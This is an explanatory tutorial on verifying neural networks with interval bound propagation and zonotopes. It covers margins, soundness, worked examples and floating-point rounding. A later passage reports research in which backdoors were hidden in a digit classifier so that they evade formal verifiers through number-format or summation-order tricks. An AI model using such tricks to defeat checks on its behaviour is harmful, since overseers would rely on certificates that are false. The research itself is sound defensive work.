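# Interval and Zonotope Bound Propagation for Verifying Neural Networks on Embeddings: Precision, Verified Volume and Cost

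## What it means to verify a network over a region of embedding space

Verifying a neural network means proving what it will output for every input in some set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that were run. Bound propagation is one of the main verification techniques, and *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan et al., 2026) describes it as a key ingredient of the leading verifiers. The technique pushes a whole region of inputs through the network one layer at a time and ends with a set that contains every output the region can produce. That set needs a simple shape to keep the computation manageable. A box has an independent lower and upper limit for each coordinate and takes little computation. A zonotope is a slanted shape that also records how coordinates vary together, so it takes more computation but usually fits the true outputs more closely.

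A network that processes language takes embeddings as its inputs. An embedding is a vector of real numbers that represents a token (a word or a piece of a word) or a whole text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests its verifier on BERT-tiny, a small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, each represented by 128 numbers. A sentence of ten tokens enters this network as 1,280 numbers. Other systems compress a whole sentence into a single vector.

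*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason to want proofs about such inputs. Several proposed laws would require a chatbot to say that it is not human when a user asks. A component of the chatbot would then have to recognise the question in any wording, with or without typing errors. Users can word it in a nearly unlimited number of ways, of which a test set can hold only a few thousand.

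Running far more tests would not close the gap. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a picture of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels may each grow brighter, which allows more than 10<sup>1154</sup> possible pictures if the pixels are 64-bit numbers. A typical network's outputs change continuously, so two very close inputs get close outputs, but test results put no limit on how fast the outputs can change between the tested points.

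More sophisticated testing follows the network's gradients to search for a bad input, but it can also miss one. Zhang and colleagues built an example small enough to check exactly, with two tokens of four coordinates each, so the region has eight dimensions and 256 corners. They asked whether one token keeps the largest share of the model's attention throughout the region. They tested 24 combinations of input and region size. In one of them, random sampling plus a gradient search found no violation, but the exact check showed that there was one. One miss in 24 is a good record for a search, but this region had only eight dimensions, while a ten-token sentence in BERT-tiny has 1,280.

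### The property and the margin

Write the network as a function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^m$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$. Choose a region $S$ of inputs and a set $C$ of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

$$f(x) \in C \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

For most tasks, nobody can define the set $C$ by writing down what a fully correct output would be. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the examples of translation and recognising cats, tasks for which people train networks precisely because they lack a mathematical definition. They can still define narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the output label unchanged.

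For a classifier, robustness comes down to one number. The network computes a score for each class, its logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Let $y$ be the correct label of the original input. The worst-case margin over the region is

$$\delta = \min_{x \in S} \; \min_{j \neq y} \; \bigl( f_y(x) - f_j(x) \bigr).$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the correct logit is larger than every other logit at every point of $S$, so the predicted label cannot change. A proof that $\delta$ is positive is a certificate for the region.

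The formula subtracts the logits before minimising, and this order matters. Suppose that over some region the correct logit ranges from 1 to 4 and its only rival from 0 to 3. The ranges overlap, so bounding each logit separately can't prove that the correct one is always larger. But the two may rise and fall together, with the correct logit exactly 1 higher everywhere in the region. It is therefore better to bound the difference directly, as a single output of the network.

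*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) poses the problem for a transformer whose input is a sequence of embeddings. The user picks which positions may vary. Each embedding at those positions may move anywhere within distance $\epsilon$ of its original value, and the others stay fixed. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every coordinate may change independently by up to $\epsilon$, so the region around each embedding is a box; in the $\ell_2$ norm, it is a ball. Later work has kept this formulation, including *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026).

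### Why the region lies in embedding space

A ball or a box around an embedding is easy to describe, and every point in it is a valid input to the layers that follow. Sentences have no such geometric regions because words are discrete, and no word lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "great". One could instead list the permitted rewordings and run the network on all of them, but ten words with nine alternatives each already give ten billion sentences.

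Casadio and colleagues observe that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region of embedding space map back to valid sentences, a mismatch they call the embedding gap. In image recognition, by contrast, any point near a picture is another picture. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) treats the embedding gap as a missing step in a proof. The complete system consists of an embedding function, the network and a function that turns the network's output back into something meaningful. A theorem about the network alone covers only vectors, and extending it to the objects they represent requires a further argument.

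The number of tokens a certificate covers depends on the size of the region. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each BERT-tiny token to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, in the same $\ell_\infty$ norm as their boxes. The closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. Their experiments on the model use boxes with $\epsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002, so each box contains only the original token.

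Certificates at this scale apply to an adversary who changes the embedding values directly. Zhang and colleagues name gradient-based attacks and prompt tuning, which optimises input vectors that need not correspond to words. A person typing into a chat window cannot change the embeddings this way. Liu and colleagues suggest that a certified $\epsilon$ can also ease concerns about attacks that replace words with synonyms. The certificate covers any synonym whose embedding lies inside the region, but in BERT-tiny none does at these radii. The distances between word embeddings will differ in other models, so each model needs its own comparison of those distances with $\epsilon$.

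Larger regions have the opposite problem, because they can include sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues build some of their regions around several rewordings of one sentence to capture more real text. The language model Vicuna reworded a misspelt question about whether the user is talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This sentence no longer asks whether the speaker is a machine. If its embedding falls inside a certified region, the proof is still valid, but it guarantees that the classifier will misclassify the sentence.

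### Soundness, completeness and the price of an exact answer

A verification method is sound if everything it certifies is true. For bound propagation, this means that the computed set contains every value the network can reach. A sound method is complete if it always eventually proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete method may also return "unknown".

Complete methods exist for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and exact questions about it are easy to answer. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input meets given linear conditions on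 a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Searching for a counterexample means answering this question.

Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their negations, and the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that make at least one item in every clause true. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1. Negation is the linear function $1 - x$. A clause with items $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes

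$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which equals 1 if any item is 1 and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up the clauses. The sum can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. (A few more ReLUs force inputs that could take any value between 0 and 1 to stay near the ends.) A fast exact verifier would thus be a fast solver for 3-SAT and for every other problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists.

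This result concerns the worst case, and verification can be faster in practice. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ on-off combinations, but their method could ignore many of the units during the search. Still, Gehr and colleagues found that Katz's method took hours on networks of 1,200 or more neurons, while their own incomplete method took a few minutes. Transformers add further obstacles because attention multiplies two varying quantities and passes the results through exponentials, and neither operation becomes linear when split into a finite number of on-off cases.

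Shi and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound $\delta^L \le \delta$ on the margin instead. If $\delta^L$ is positive, so is $\delta$, and the region is verified. A zero or negative $\delta^L$ is inconclusive, because there may be a real counterexample or the bound may be too low.

A soundness proof that assumes exact real arithmetic may not hold for the running program, because computers round. A positive margin smaller than the rounding error might vanish when the program runs. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that is also sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic.

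### Larger sets are cheaper and prove less

An example from Gehr and colleagues shows how a verifier can fail to prove a true property. The inputs are four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the first output of a single linear layer is $y_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$. At these points $y_1$ equals −1, 1, −1 and 2, so it never falls below −1. A verifier that encloses the points in a shape has to bound $y_1$ over the whole shape, which can include points where $y_1$ is below −1.

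| Enclosing shape | Range of $y_1$ | Proves $y_1 \ge -2$? | Proves $y_1 \ge -1$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −3 to 3 | no | no |
| Zonotope | −2 to 2 | yes | no |
| Polyhedron | −1 to 2 | yes | yes |

The box and the zonotope both limit $x_1$ to the range 0 to 2 and $x_2$ to the range 1 to 3, but they differ at the corners. The box contains the point (0, 3), where $y_1$ is −3, although none of the four inputs lies near it. The zonotope excludes this corner because it links part of the variation in $x_1$ to part of the variation in $x_2$. The polyhedron can have whatever flat sides the user needs, so it fits the four points as tightly as any convex shape can.

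People use boxes, despite their imprecision, because they take less time and memory to propagate. A box needs only two numbers per coordinate at every layer, however deep the network. A zonotope needs a list of vectors that tends to grow from layer to layer, and general polyhedra become impractical even sooner. A verifier therefore trades precision for time at each layer, and it propagates any over-approximation from early layers through later ones as if it were real variation in the input.

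After returning "unknown", a verifier can still try to settle the property with more computation. Liu and colleagues, who call an "unknown" on a true property a false alarm, tighten the bounds step by step until the proof succeeds or time runs out. Other verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the region into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. This can give complete answers even though the fast method used to bound each piece is incomplete.

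Researchers compare methods by three measures. The certified rate is the share of tested regions or queries that a method certifies. The certified radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which a method can certify the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an input, and researchers usually find it by binary search. The verified volume is the volume of embedding space that the certified regions cover.

Casadio and colleagues found that shrinking the balls around their sentences raised the certified rate but left fewer unseen sentences inside, so a high rate on tiny regions may be of little use. A low rate may reflect an imprecise method rather than a network that isn't robust, and attacks help to tell the two apart. A region in which an attack finds a counterexample is not robust, so the true share of robust regions lies between the certified rate and the share in which attacks find no counterexample.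 When these two figures are close, a more precise method could certify few additional regions.

### Origins

Interval arithmetic computes with a lower and an upper limit in place of a single number. The mathematician Ramon Moore developed it in the 1960s to track errors in numerical calculation. Boetius and colleagues cite a later textbook by Moore and co-authors as the source of interval bound propagation, the method that carries boxes through a network.

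The general theory came from the analysis of computer programs. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, described how to run a program on approximate descriptions of its possible values, and proved that the conclusions stay consistent with what the program does. Intervals and zonotopes are two kinds of description. The introductory page *Abstract Interpretation* explains that no tool can be complete for programs in general, because the underlying questions are undecidable. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers has a finite number of cases, so a complete tool is possible, and the obstacle is computing time.

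In 2018, Gehr and colleagues applied boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from program analysis to image classifiers by rewriting each layer as a set of linear maps with conditions attached. They proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, and proved substantially more of these properties with zonotopes than with boxes. DeepZ followed in the same year with approximations designed for neural networks, including those with smooth activation functions. In 2020, Shi and colleagues extended verification to transformers. They used linear upper and lower bounds instead of zonotopes, and compared their results against interval bound propagation as a baseline.

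## How interval bound propagation works

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the single value each neuron has in an ordinary run on one input with a lower and an upper limit that hold for the whole input region. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the method for image classifiers. IBP needs a rule for each kind of layer and a check on the final scores.

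### The rules

The input region is a box around the embedding, in which every coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. For these layers it is easiest to describe the box by its centre $c$ and a vector $r$ of radii, one per coordinate. The output box then has

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all its minus signs removed.

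This follows from writing each input coordinate as $c_j + d_j$, with $d_j$ between $-r_j$ and $r_j$. Output $i$ then differs from its central value by $\sum_j W_{ij} d_j$. The largest value of this sum is $\sum_j |W_{ij}| r_j$, reached when each $d_j$ has size $r_j$ and the same sign as $W_{ij}$. For the output $2x_1 - x_2$ in the earlier table, the box has centre (1, 2) and both radii are 1. The rule gives a centre of 0 and a radius of 2 + 1 = 3, so the range is −3 to 3.

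The rule is simpler for activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, because the output limits are the function's values at the two input limits. ReLU, for example, turns the interval from −1 to 3 into the interval from 0 to 3. For a function that changes direction, the rule must also include any turning point inside the input interval. SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 before it rises, so if the input interval contains the point where this minimum occurs, the minimum is the lower output limit.

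A verifier uses centres and radii for affine layers, and lower and upper limits for activations. Converting between them takes little time compared with the matrix multiplications. Boetius and colleagues write the affine rule directly in terms of limits. To get the lower output limit, they pair positive weights with the lower input limits and negative weights with the upper ones. This form gives the same result but takes four matrix multiplications per layer instead of two.

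Interval bound propagation is sound for the whole network because each of its rules is sound. If a box contains every value that can reach a layer, and the layer's rule accounts for every point in that box, then the next box contains every value that can leave the layer.

### The margin check

After the last layer, the verifier has a lower and upper bound for every logit. The simplest check subtracts the upper bound of each other logit from the lower bound of the correct class's logit. If all the differences are positive, the verifier certifies the region.

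To avoid the precision lost by bounding the logits separately, Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction into the last affine layer. Let $z$ be the vector that enters this layer, and let $w_y$ and $w_j$ be the rows of weights for the correct class and a rival. Then

$$f_y - f_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot z + (b_y - b_j).$$

The margin is now a single affine output, and the rule gives it a radius of $|w_y - w_j| \cdot r$ instead of $(|w_y| + |w_j|) \cdot r$. If neuron $k$ pushes both logits in the same direction, meaning its weights in the two rows have the same sign, folding reduces the radius by twice the smaller weight's magnitude times $r_k$; if the signs differ, the neuron's contribution to the radius is unchanged.

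The earlier example of two overlapping logits can be built with $f_y = z + 1$ and $f_j = z$, where $z$ is between 0 and 3. Bounding the logits separately gives a margin of at least 1 − 3 = −2, which doesn't prove that $f_y$ is larger than $f_j$. In the folded layer, $z$ cancels and the margin is exactly 1.

### Where the precision goes

For a single affine layer, IBP gives the tightest possible box, since some point in the input box reaches each limit of the output box. But the true outputs rarely fill that box. *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, a tutorial notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, illustrates this with a layer that rotates a rectangle of inputs. An upright box around the rotated rectangle includes corners that no input maps to, and IBP treats these corners as possible inputs to the next layer.

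If two layers each rotate a square of radius 1 by 45 degrees, the combined quarter turn maps the square onto itself, so the true radius is still 1. IBP computes a radius of about 1.41 after the first rotation and 2 after the second. Numerical analysts call this overestimation the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a map that shortens every vector by about 15% while multiplying the radius of the box by 1.2. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that the excess can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

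Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the loss as a formula. For two linear layers with no activation between them, and an input radius of $\epsilon$ in every coordinate,

$$r_{\text{tightest}} = |W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. An input can affect an output through several neurons, raising it through some and lowering it through others. Multiplying the matrices first lets these effects cancel. IBP removes the minus signs at each layer, so it adds up effects that should cancel.

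The underlying difficulty, called the dependency problem, is that interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a quantity as a separate quantity. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that computes $x + (-x)$. The output is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1, IBP returns the interval $[-1, 1]$ because it adds the bounds of $x$ and $-x$ as though they could vary independently.

Equivalent expressions for the same function can therefore give different bounds. For $x$ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic on $x^2 + x$ gives −1 to 2. The equivalent expression $(x + \tfrac12)^2 - \tfrac14$ contains $x$ only once and gives the exact range, −¼ to 2. Folding the margin into the last layer is a rewriting of this kind. The activations between earlier layers usually prevent such a merger.

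### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The input box has centre (0, 0) and radii (1, 1). Both sums in the first layer have weights of absolute value 1, so each has centre 0 and radius 2. ReLU changes each interval from [-2, 2] to [0, 2], and the last layer adds the two intervals to give [0, 4].

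| Quantity | IBP centre and radius | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 ± 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 ± 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| $h_1$ | 1 ± 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $h_2$ | 1 ± 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $y$ | 2 ± 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

Every range is exact except in the last row. For $y$ to reach 4, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would both have to equal 2. But $h_1 = 2$ requires $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, while $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. IBP allows $x_2$ to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other.

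The true maximum is 2, as checking which neurons are on shows. If both are on, $x_2$ cancels and $y = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is on, $y$ is either $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, which is also at most 2. If neither is on, $y$ is 0. The pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that the network can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). IBP replaces this triangle with a square of twice the area, and the square's extra corner, (2, 2), gives the false maximum.

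IBP's range for $y$ is twice as wide as the true one, a looseness of 2. It cannot prove, for example, that $y$ never exceeds 3. (The usual zonotope rule gives −1 to 3 here, a better upper limit but a worse lower one.)

Splitting the region recovers some of the precision. Cutting the range of $x_2$ into $n$ equal slices and running IBP on each lowers the largest upper limit to $2 + 2/n$, which is 3 for two slices and 2.1 for twenty. This works well when one coordinate causes the imprecision, but halving each of the 1,280 coordinates of a ten-token sentence in BERT-tiny would create $2^{1280}$ pieces.

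The same kind of error can make IBP fail on a robust classifier. In a small two-class example from Mao and colleagues, the rival's score minus the correct class's score never rises above −0.3 in the region, so the label doesn't change. IBP puts the maximum at 0.6 and cannot certify the region. Mao and colleagues also prove that a continuous classifier is robust on a region exactly when the tightest box around its score differences is enough to certify it. The error therefore comes from using boxes at the layers before the output.

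### What it costs

With centres and radii, IBP performs two matrix multiplications where the network performs one, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) counts four, which matches the affine rule written with lower and upper limits. The same paper estimates that methods based on linear bounds need computation proportional to the number of input coordinates. For the ten-token sentence, this means on the order of a thousand network evaluations, although the constant depends on the method.

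IBP also needs little memory. The verifier stores only two numbers per neuron, and it can discard the limits of earlier layers because each layer's limits depend only on those of the layer before. According to the tutorial notebook, zonotopes can take hundreds of times more memory. IBP's rules are ordinary matrix operations, so they run on GPUs with the same software as the network.

IBP takes little compute, so it is useful even to verifiers that need better final bounds. If IBP shows that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative in the region, an exact solver can replace the ReLU with a linear function. The solver then has to try both states only for unstable neurons, whose input intervals contain zero. Both neurons in the worked example are unstable, so IBP would not reduce the solver's work there.

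### Rounding

The rules above assume exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers with limited precision and round the result of nearly every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, stresses that a sound verifier has to account for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's.

Outward rounding accounts for rounding error in the verifier's calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Suppose a machine rounds results to one decimal place and adds the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 to the interval from 0.06 to 0.08. The exact answer is 0.16 to 0.88. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.2 to 0.9, which leaves out 0.16, while outward rounding gives 0.1 to 0.9. Xie and Alanwar recheck most of their certificates with outward rounding. They state that the certificates apply to the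 network in real arithmetic, not to a deployed version that uses 32-bit numbers.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed network outputs. IBP with outward rounding is theoretically sound, but its bounds can still miss the deployed network's output because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions.

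Their counterexample adds 1, 1 and a large number. In the 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A network that starts with 16,777,216 and adds 1 twice gets 16,777,216 because each sum rounds back down. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets 16,777,218. Both additions are exact in that order, so outward rounding doesn't widen the interval, and the verifier's bounds exclude the network's actual output.

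If the verifier adds in the same order and the same format as the network, its interval contains the network's floating-point sum. But GPUs divide long sums among parallel processors, and the order can change from run to run. A verifier would then have to find the order that gives the smallest or largest result. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the smallest result, and they suspect the general problem is NP-hard.

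More precise methods have the same problem. DeepPoly and CROWN, which carry linear formulas through the network, reduce to interval arithmetic when adding constants, so the same counterexample applies. Zonotope verifiers such as DeepZ widen each sum slightly to allow for rounding, but Szász and colleagues use a sum of nine 1s and one large number to prove that this allowance is too small for some orders of addition.

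They then hid backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, so that a change in number format or in the order of addition would make it misclassify. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers but 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested, including DeepZ, detected the backdoor that depended on the number format or the hardest order-dependent backdoor, though the order-dependent one never activated in the eight environments where they ran the network.

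Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates in untampered networks that they had trained to resist attacks. They adjusted an image's brightness until an exact verifier could only just certify it, then searched nearby for an image that the network misclassified. Murray tested a verifier that certifies a region by bounding how fast the network's outputs can change. For three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, the search found counterexamples only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none for any certified test image at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. After Murray altered one network's biases to magnify the rounding errors, 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the standard radius turned out to be false.

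With 16-bit numbers, the same search found counterexamples for the unaltered networks at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. The boxes that Zhang and colleagues used for BERT-tiny, with $\epsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002, fall in that range, so rounding could matter at these radii if someone ran a language model in 16-bit arithmetic. This doesn't show that those certificates would fail, because the networks and distance measures differ and the search focused on areas near decision boundaries.

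According to Murray, many widely used verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA, assume real arithmetic throughout. Accounting for the network's rounding can reduce the number of inputs a verifier certifies. When Murray's image classifiers ran with 64-bit numbers, GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, lost no certificates from accounting for rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 97.09% to 90.46% on one classifier of handwritten digits, and from 41.26% to 0.02% on a classifier of small colour photographs.

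## How zonotopes keep track of dependencies

In the worked example, IBP's upper limit was too high because IBP allowed $x_2$ to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. A zonotope reduces this kind of error by writing every neuron's value as a formula in a shared set of variables. When a later layer combines two neurons, terms in the same variable can cancel.

### Centre, generators and factors

A zonotope in $n$ dimensions consists of a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. The columns are its generators. The zonotope is the set

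$$Z = \{\, c + G\beta \;:\; \beta_1, \dots, \beta_p \in [-1, 1] \,\}.$$

Each factor $\beta_j$ multiplies one generator and varies independently of the other factors. Coordinate $i$ equals $c_i + \sum_j G_{ij}\beta_j$, so two coordinates depend on each other if their formulas share a factor.

The four points in the earlier table lie in the zonotope

$$x_1 = 1 + \tfrac12\beta_1 + \tfrac12\beta_2, \qquad x_2 = 2 + \tfrac12\beta_1 + \tfrac12\beta_3.$$

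This zonotope excludes the box's corner (0, 3) because $x_1 = 0$ requires $\beta_1 = -1$, while $x_2 = 3$ requires $\beta_1 = 1$.

A box is a zonotope in which each generator changes only one coordinate. The verifier can therefore represent the box around an embedding exactly, with the embedding as the centre and $\epsilon$ times the identity matrix as $G$. If every token in a ten-token sentence may vary, the verifier starts with 1,280 generators for BERT-tiny.

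*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a cube. The factors $\beta$ range over a $p$-dimensional cube, and $c + G\beta$ projects this cube into the $n$ dimensions of the layer. Each layer changes the projection, but the factors that describe the input keep the same meaning through to the output.

### Affine layers are exact

Putting the zonotope's formula into an affine layer gives

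$$W(c + G\beta) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)\beta.$$

The result is another zonotope, with centre $Wc + b$ and generators $WG$. It contains exactly the points that the layer can produce from the old one. To find the limits of coordinate $i$, the verifier sets every factor to 1 or −1, whichever pushes the coordinate further in the chosen direction:

$$c_i - \sum_j |G_{ij}| \quad\text{to}\quad c_i + \sum_j |G_{ij}|.$$

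For $y_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and the zonotope above, the formula becomes $\tfrac12\beta_1 + \beta_2 - \tfrac12\beta_3$. The coefficients' absolute values add up to 2, which gives the range of −2 to 2 in the earlier table.

IBP takes absolute values of the coefficients at every layer, whereas a zonotope verifier does so only when it needs a numerical bound. The zonotope verifier therefore finds the tightest possible box after any series of affine layers. For example, after the square of radius 1 is rotated twice by 45 degrees, the zonotope verifier gives a box of radius 1, while IBP gives one of radius 2. In the network that computes $x + (-x)$, the zonotope's coefficients cancel and the output is exactly 0.

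The margin check benefits in the same way. The difference between two logits is an affine function of them, so the verifier subtracts one logit's row of $G$ from the other's before taking absolute values. It does not need to fold the subtraction into the last layer's weights.

### The ReLU rule

ReLU needs an approximation only for unstable neurons. If a neuron's input $x$ is never negative in the region, ReLU leaves its formula unchanged, and if $x$ is never positive, the output is 0. But if $x$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, ReLU's graph has a bend inside the range, and no single linear formula can match it. The verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines instead:

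$$y = \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\beta_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the slope of the lines, and a new factor $\beta_{\text{new}}$ covers the band between them. This factor has its own column in $G$, so each unstable neuron adds one generator.

To find the best slope, consider how far ReLU's output lies above $\lambda x$, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The difference is 0 at $x = 0$ and grows in a straight line on both sides, reaching $-\lambda l$ at the left end and $(1-\lambda)u$ at the right end. The band must be as tall as the larger of these two values. A steeper slope raises the first and lowers the second, so the band is shortest when they are equal:

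$$-\lambda l = (1-\lambda)u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

DeepZ uses this rule. In the plane of the neuron's input and output, the band is a parallelogram, and Singh and colleagues proved that this slope gives it the smallest possible area among rules that change only the formula of the neuron's output. The proof does not cover the volume of the whole zonotope. Minimising that volume would take too much computation, and the verifier could no longer treat each neuron separately.

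The rule gives the correct upper limit, $u$, but its lower limit, $\lambda l$, is negative, although ReLU's output never is. A slope of 0, which IBP in effect uses at every unstable neuron, would give the correct range of 0 to $u$. But the formula would then be $\tfrac{u}{2} + \tfrac{u}{2}\beta_{\text{new}}$, which contains none of the input's factors, so later layers could not cancel anything.

DeepZ has a similar rule for sigmoid and tanh. These functions are steepest in the middle, so over any interval the smallest slope is at one of the two ends. The rule draws a line with this slope through each end of the graph. The function rises at least as fast as the lines, so it stays between them. For a sigmoid whose input $x$ ranges from −2 to 2, the result is about $0.5 + 0.105x + 0.171\beta_{\text{new}}$. Slightly more than half of the output's variation stays linked to the input, and the limits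 are the same as IBP's.

Gehr and colleagues' verifier handled ReLU with a general operation for merging zonotopes. According to Singh and colleagues, it was much slower and less precise than DeepZ. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to verify, DeepZ certified 97% of the handwritten digit images tested at $\epsilon = 0.1$, in 133 seconds on average.

### The worked example with a zonotope

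In the earlier example, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so $x_1 = \beta_1$ and $x_2 = \beta_2$. The two sums are $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ and $\beta_1 - \beta_2$, and each ranges from −2 to 2. Both neurons are therefore unstable, with $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $\mu = \tfrac12$.

| Quantity | Formula | Zonotope range | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_1 + \tfrac12\beta_2 + \tfrac12\beta_3$ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
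| $h_2$ | $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_1 - \tfrac12\beta_2 + \tfrac12\beta_4$ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $y = h_1 + h_2$ | $1 + \beta_1 + \tfrac12\beta_3 + \tfrac12\beta_4$ | −1 to 3 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

The factor $\beta_2$ cancels in the last row, which lowers the upper limit from IBP's 4 to 3. But the two ReLU approximations allow negative outputs, so the lower limit falls from IBP's 0 to −1. Each method can therefore prove a limit on $y$ that the other cannot. Both ranges are 4 wide, so both methods have a looseness of 2.

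The zonotope does worse than IBP on the area it allows for the pair $(h_1, h_2)$. Its area is 7, even though each ReLU band has the smallest possible area in its own plane. IBP's square has area 4, and the true triangle has area 2. Neither method is always tighter after a nonlinear layer.

A verifier can run both and keep the tighter limit on each side. Every reachable value lies in both ranges, so it lies in their intersection, which here is 0 to 3. The looseness falls to 1.5. Running IBP as well adds almost no computation.

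Intersecting the zonotope and IBP ranges in earlier layers can also save generators. Suppose another ReLU follows $y$. Using only the zonotope's range of −1 to 3, the verifier would have to treat the neuron as unstable and add a generator. But IBP's lower limit of 0 shows that the neuron is always on, so the formula for $y$ passes through unchanged.

The zonotope does better on a smaller region. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network with the same weights but let each input range only from 0 to 1. The first neuron is then always on, and only the second needs an approximation. The area-minimising rule gives an output range of 0 to 2.5, compared with 0 to 3 for IBP and a true range of 0 to 2. (Athavale and colleagues get 0 to 3 from their zonotope because their example uses an error term of $\tfrac12$, where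 $\tfrac14$ would be enough.)

### How generators accumulate

A zonotope starts with one generator for each input coordinate that can vary, and gains another at every unstable neuron. The ReLU rule is quick to compute because it only scales one row of $G$ and adds an entry. Most of the computation is in the affine layers, where the verifier multiplies every generator by the weight matrix.

In a network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, the first weight matrix multiplies 1,000 generators, the second 2,000 and the tenth 10,000. All ten layers together need 55,000 matrix-vector products, while an ordinary run on one input needs ten. The zonotope takes about 5,500 times as much computation as an ordinary run, and IBP takes about twice as much as an ordinary run.

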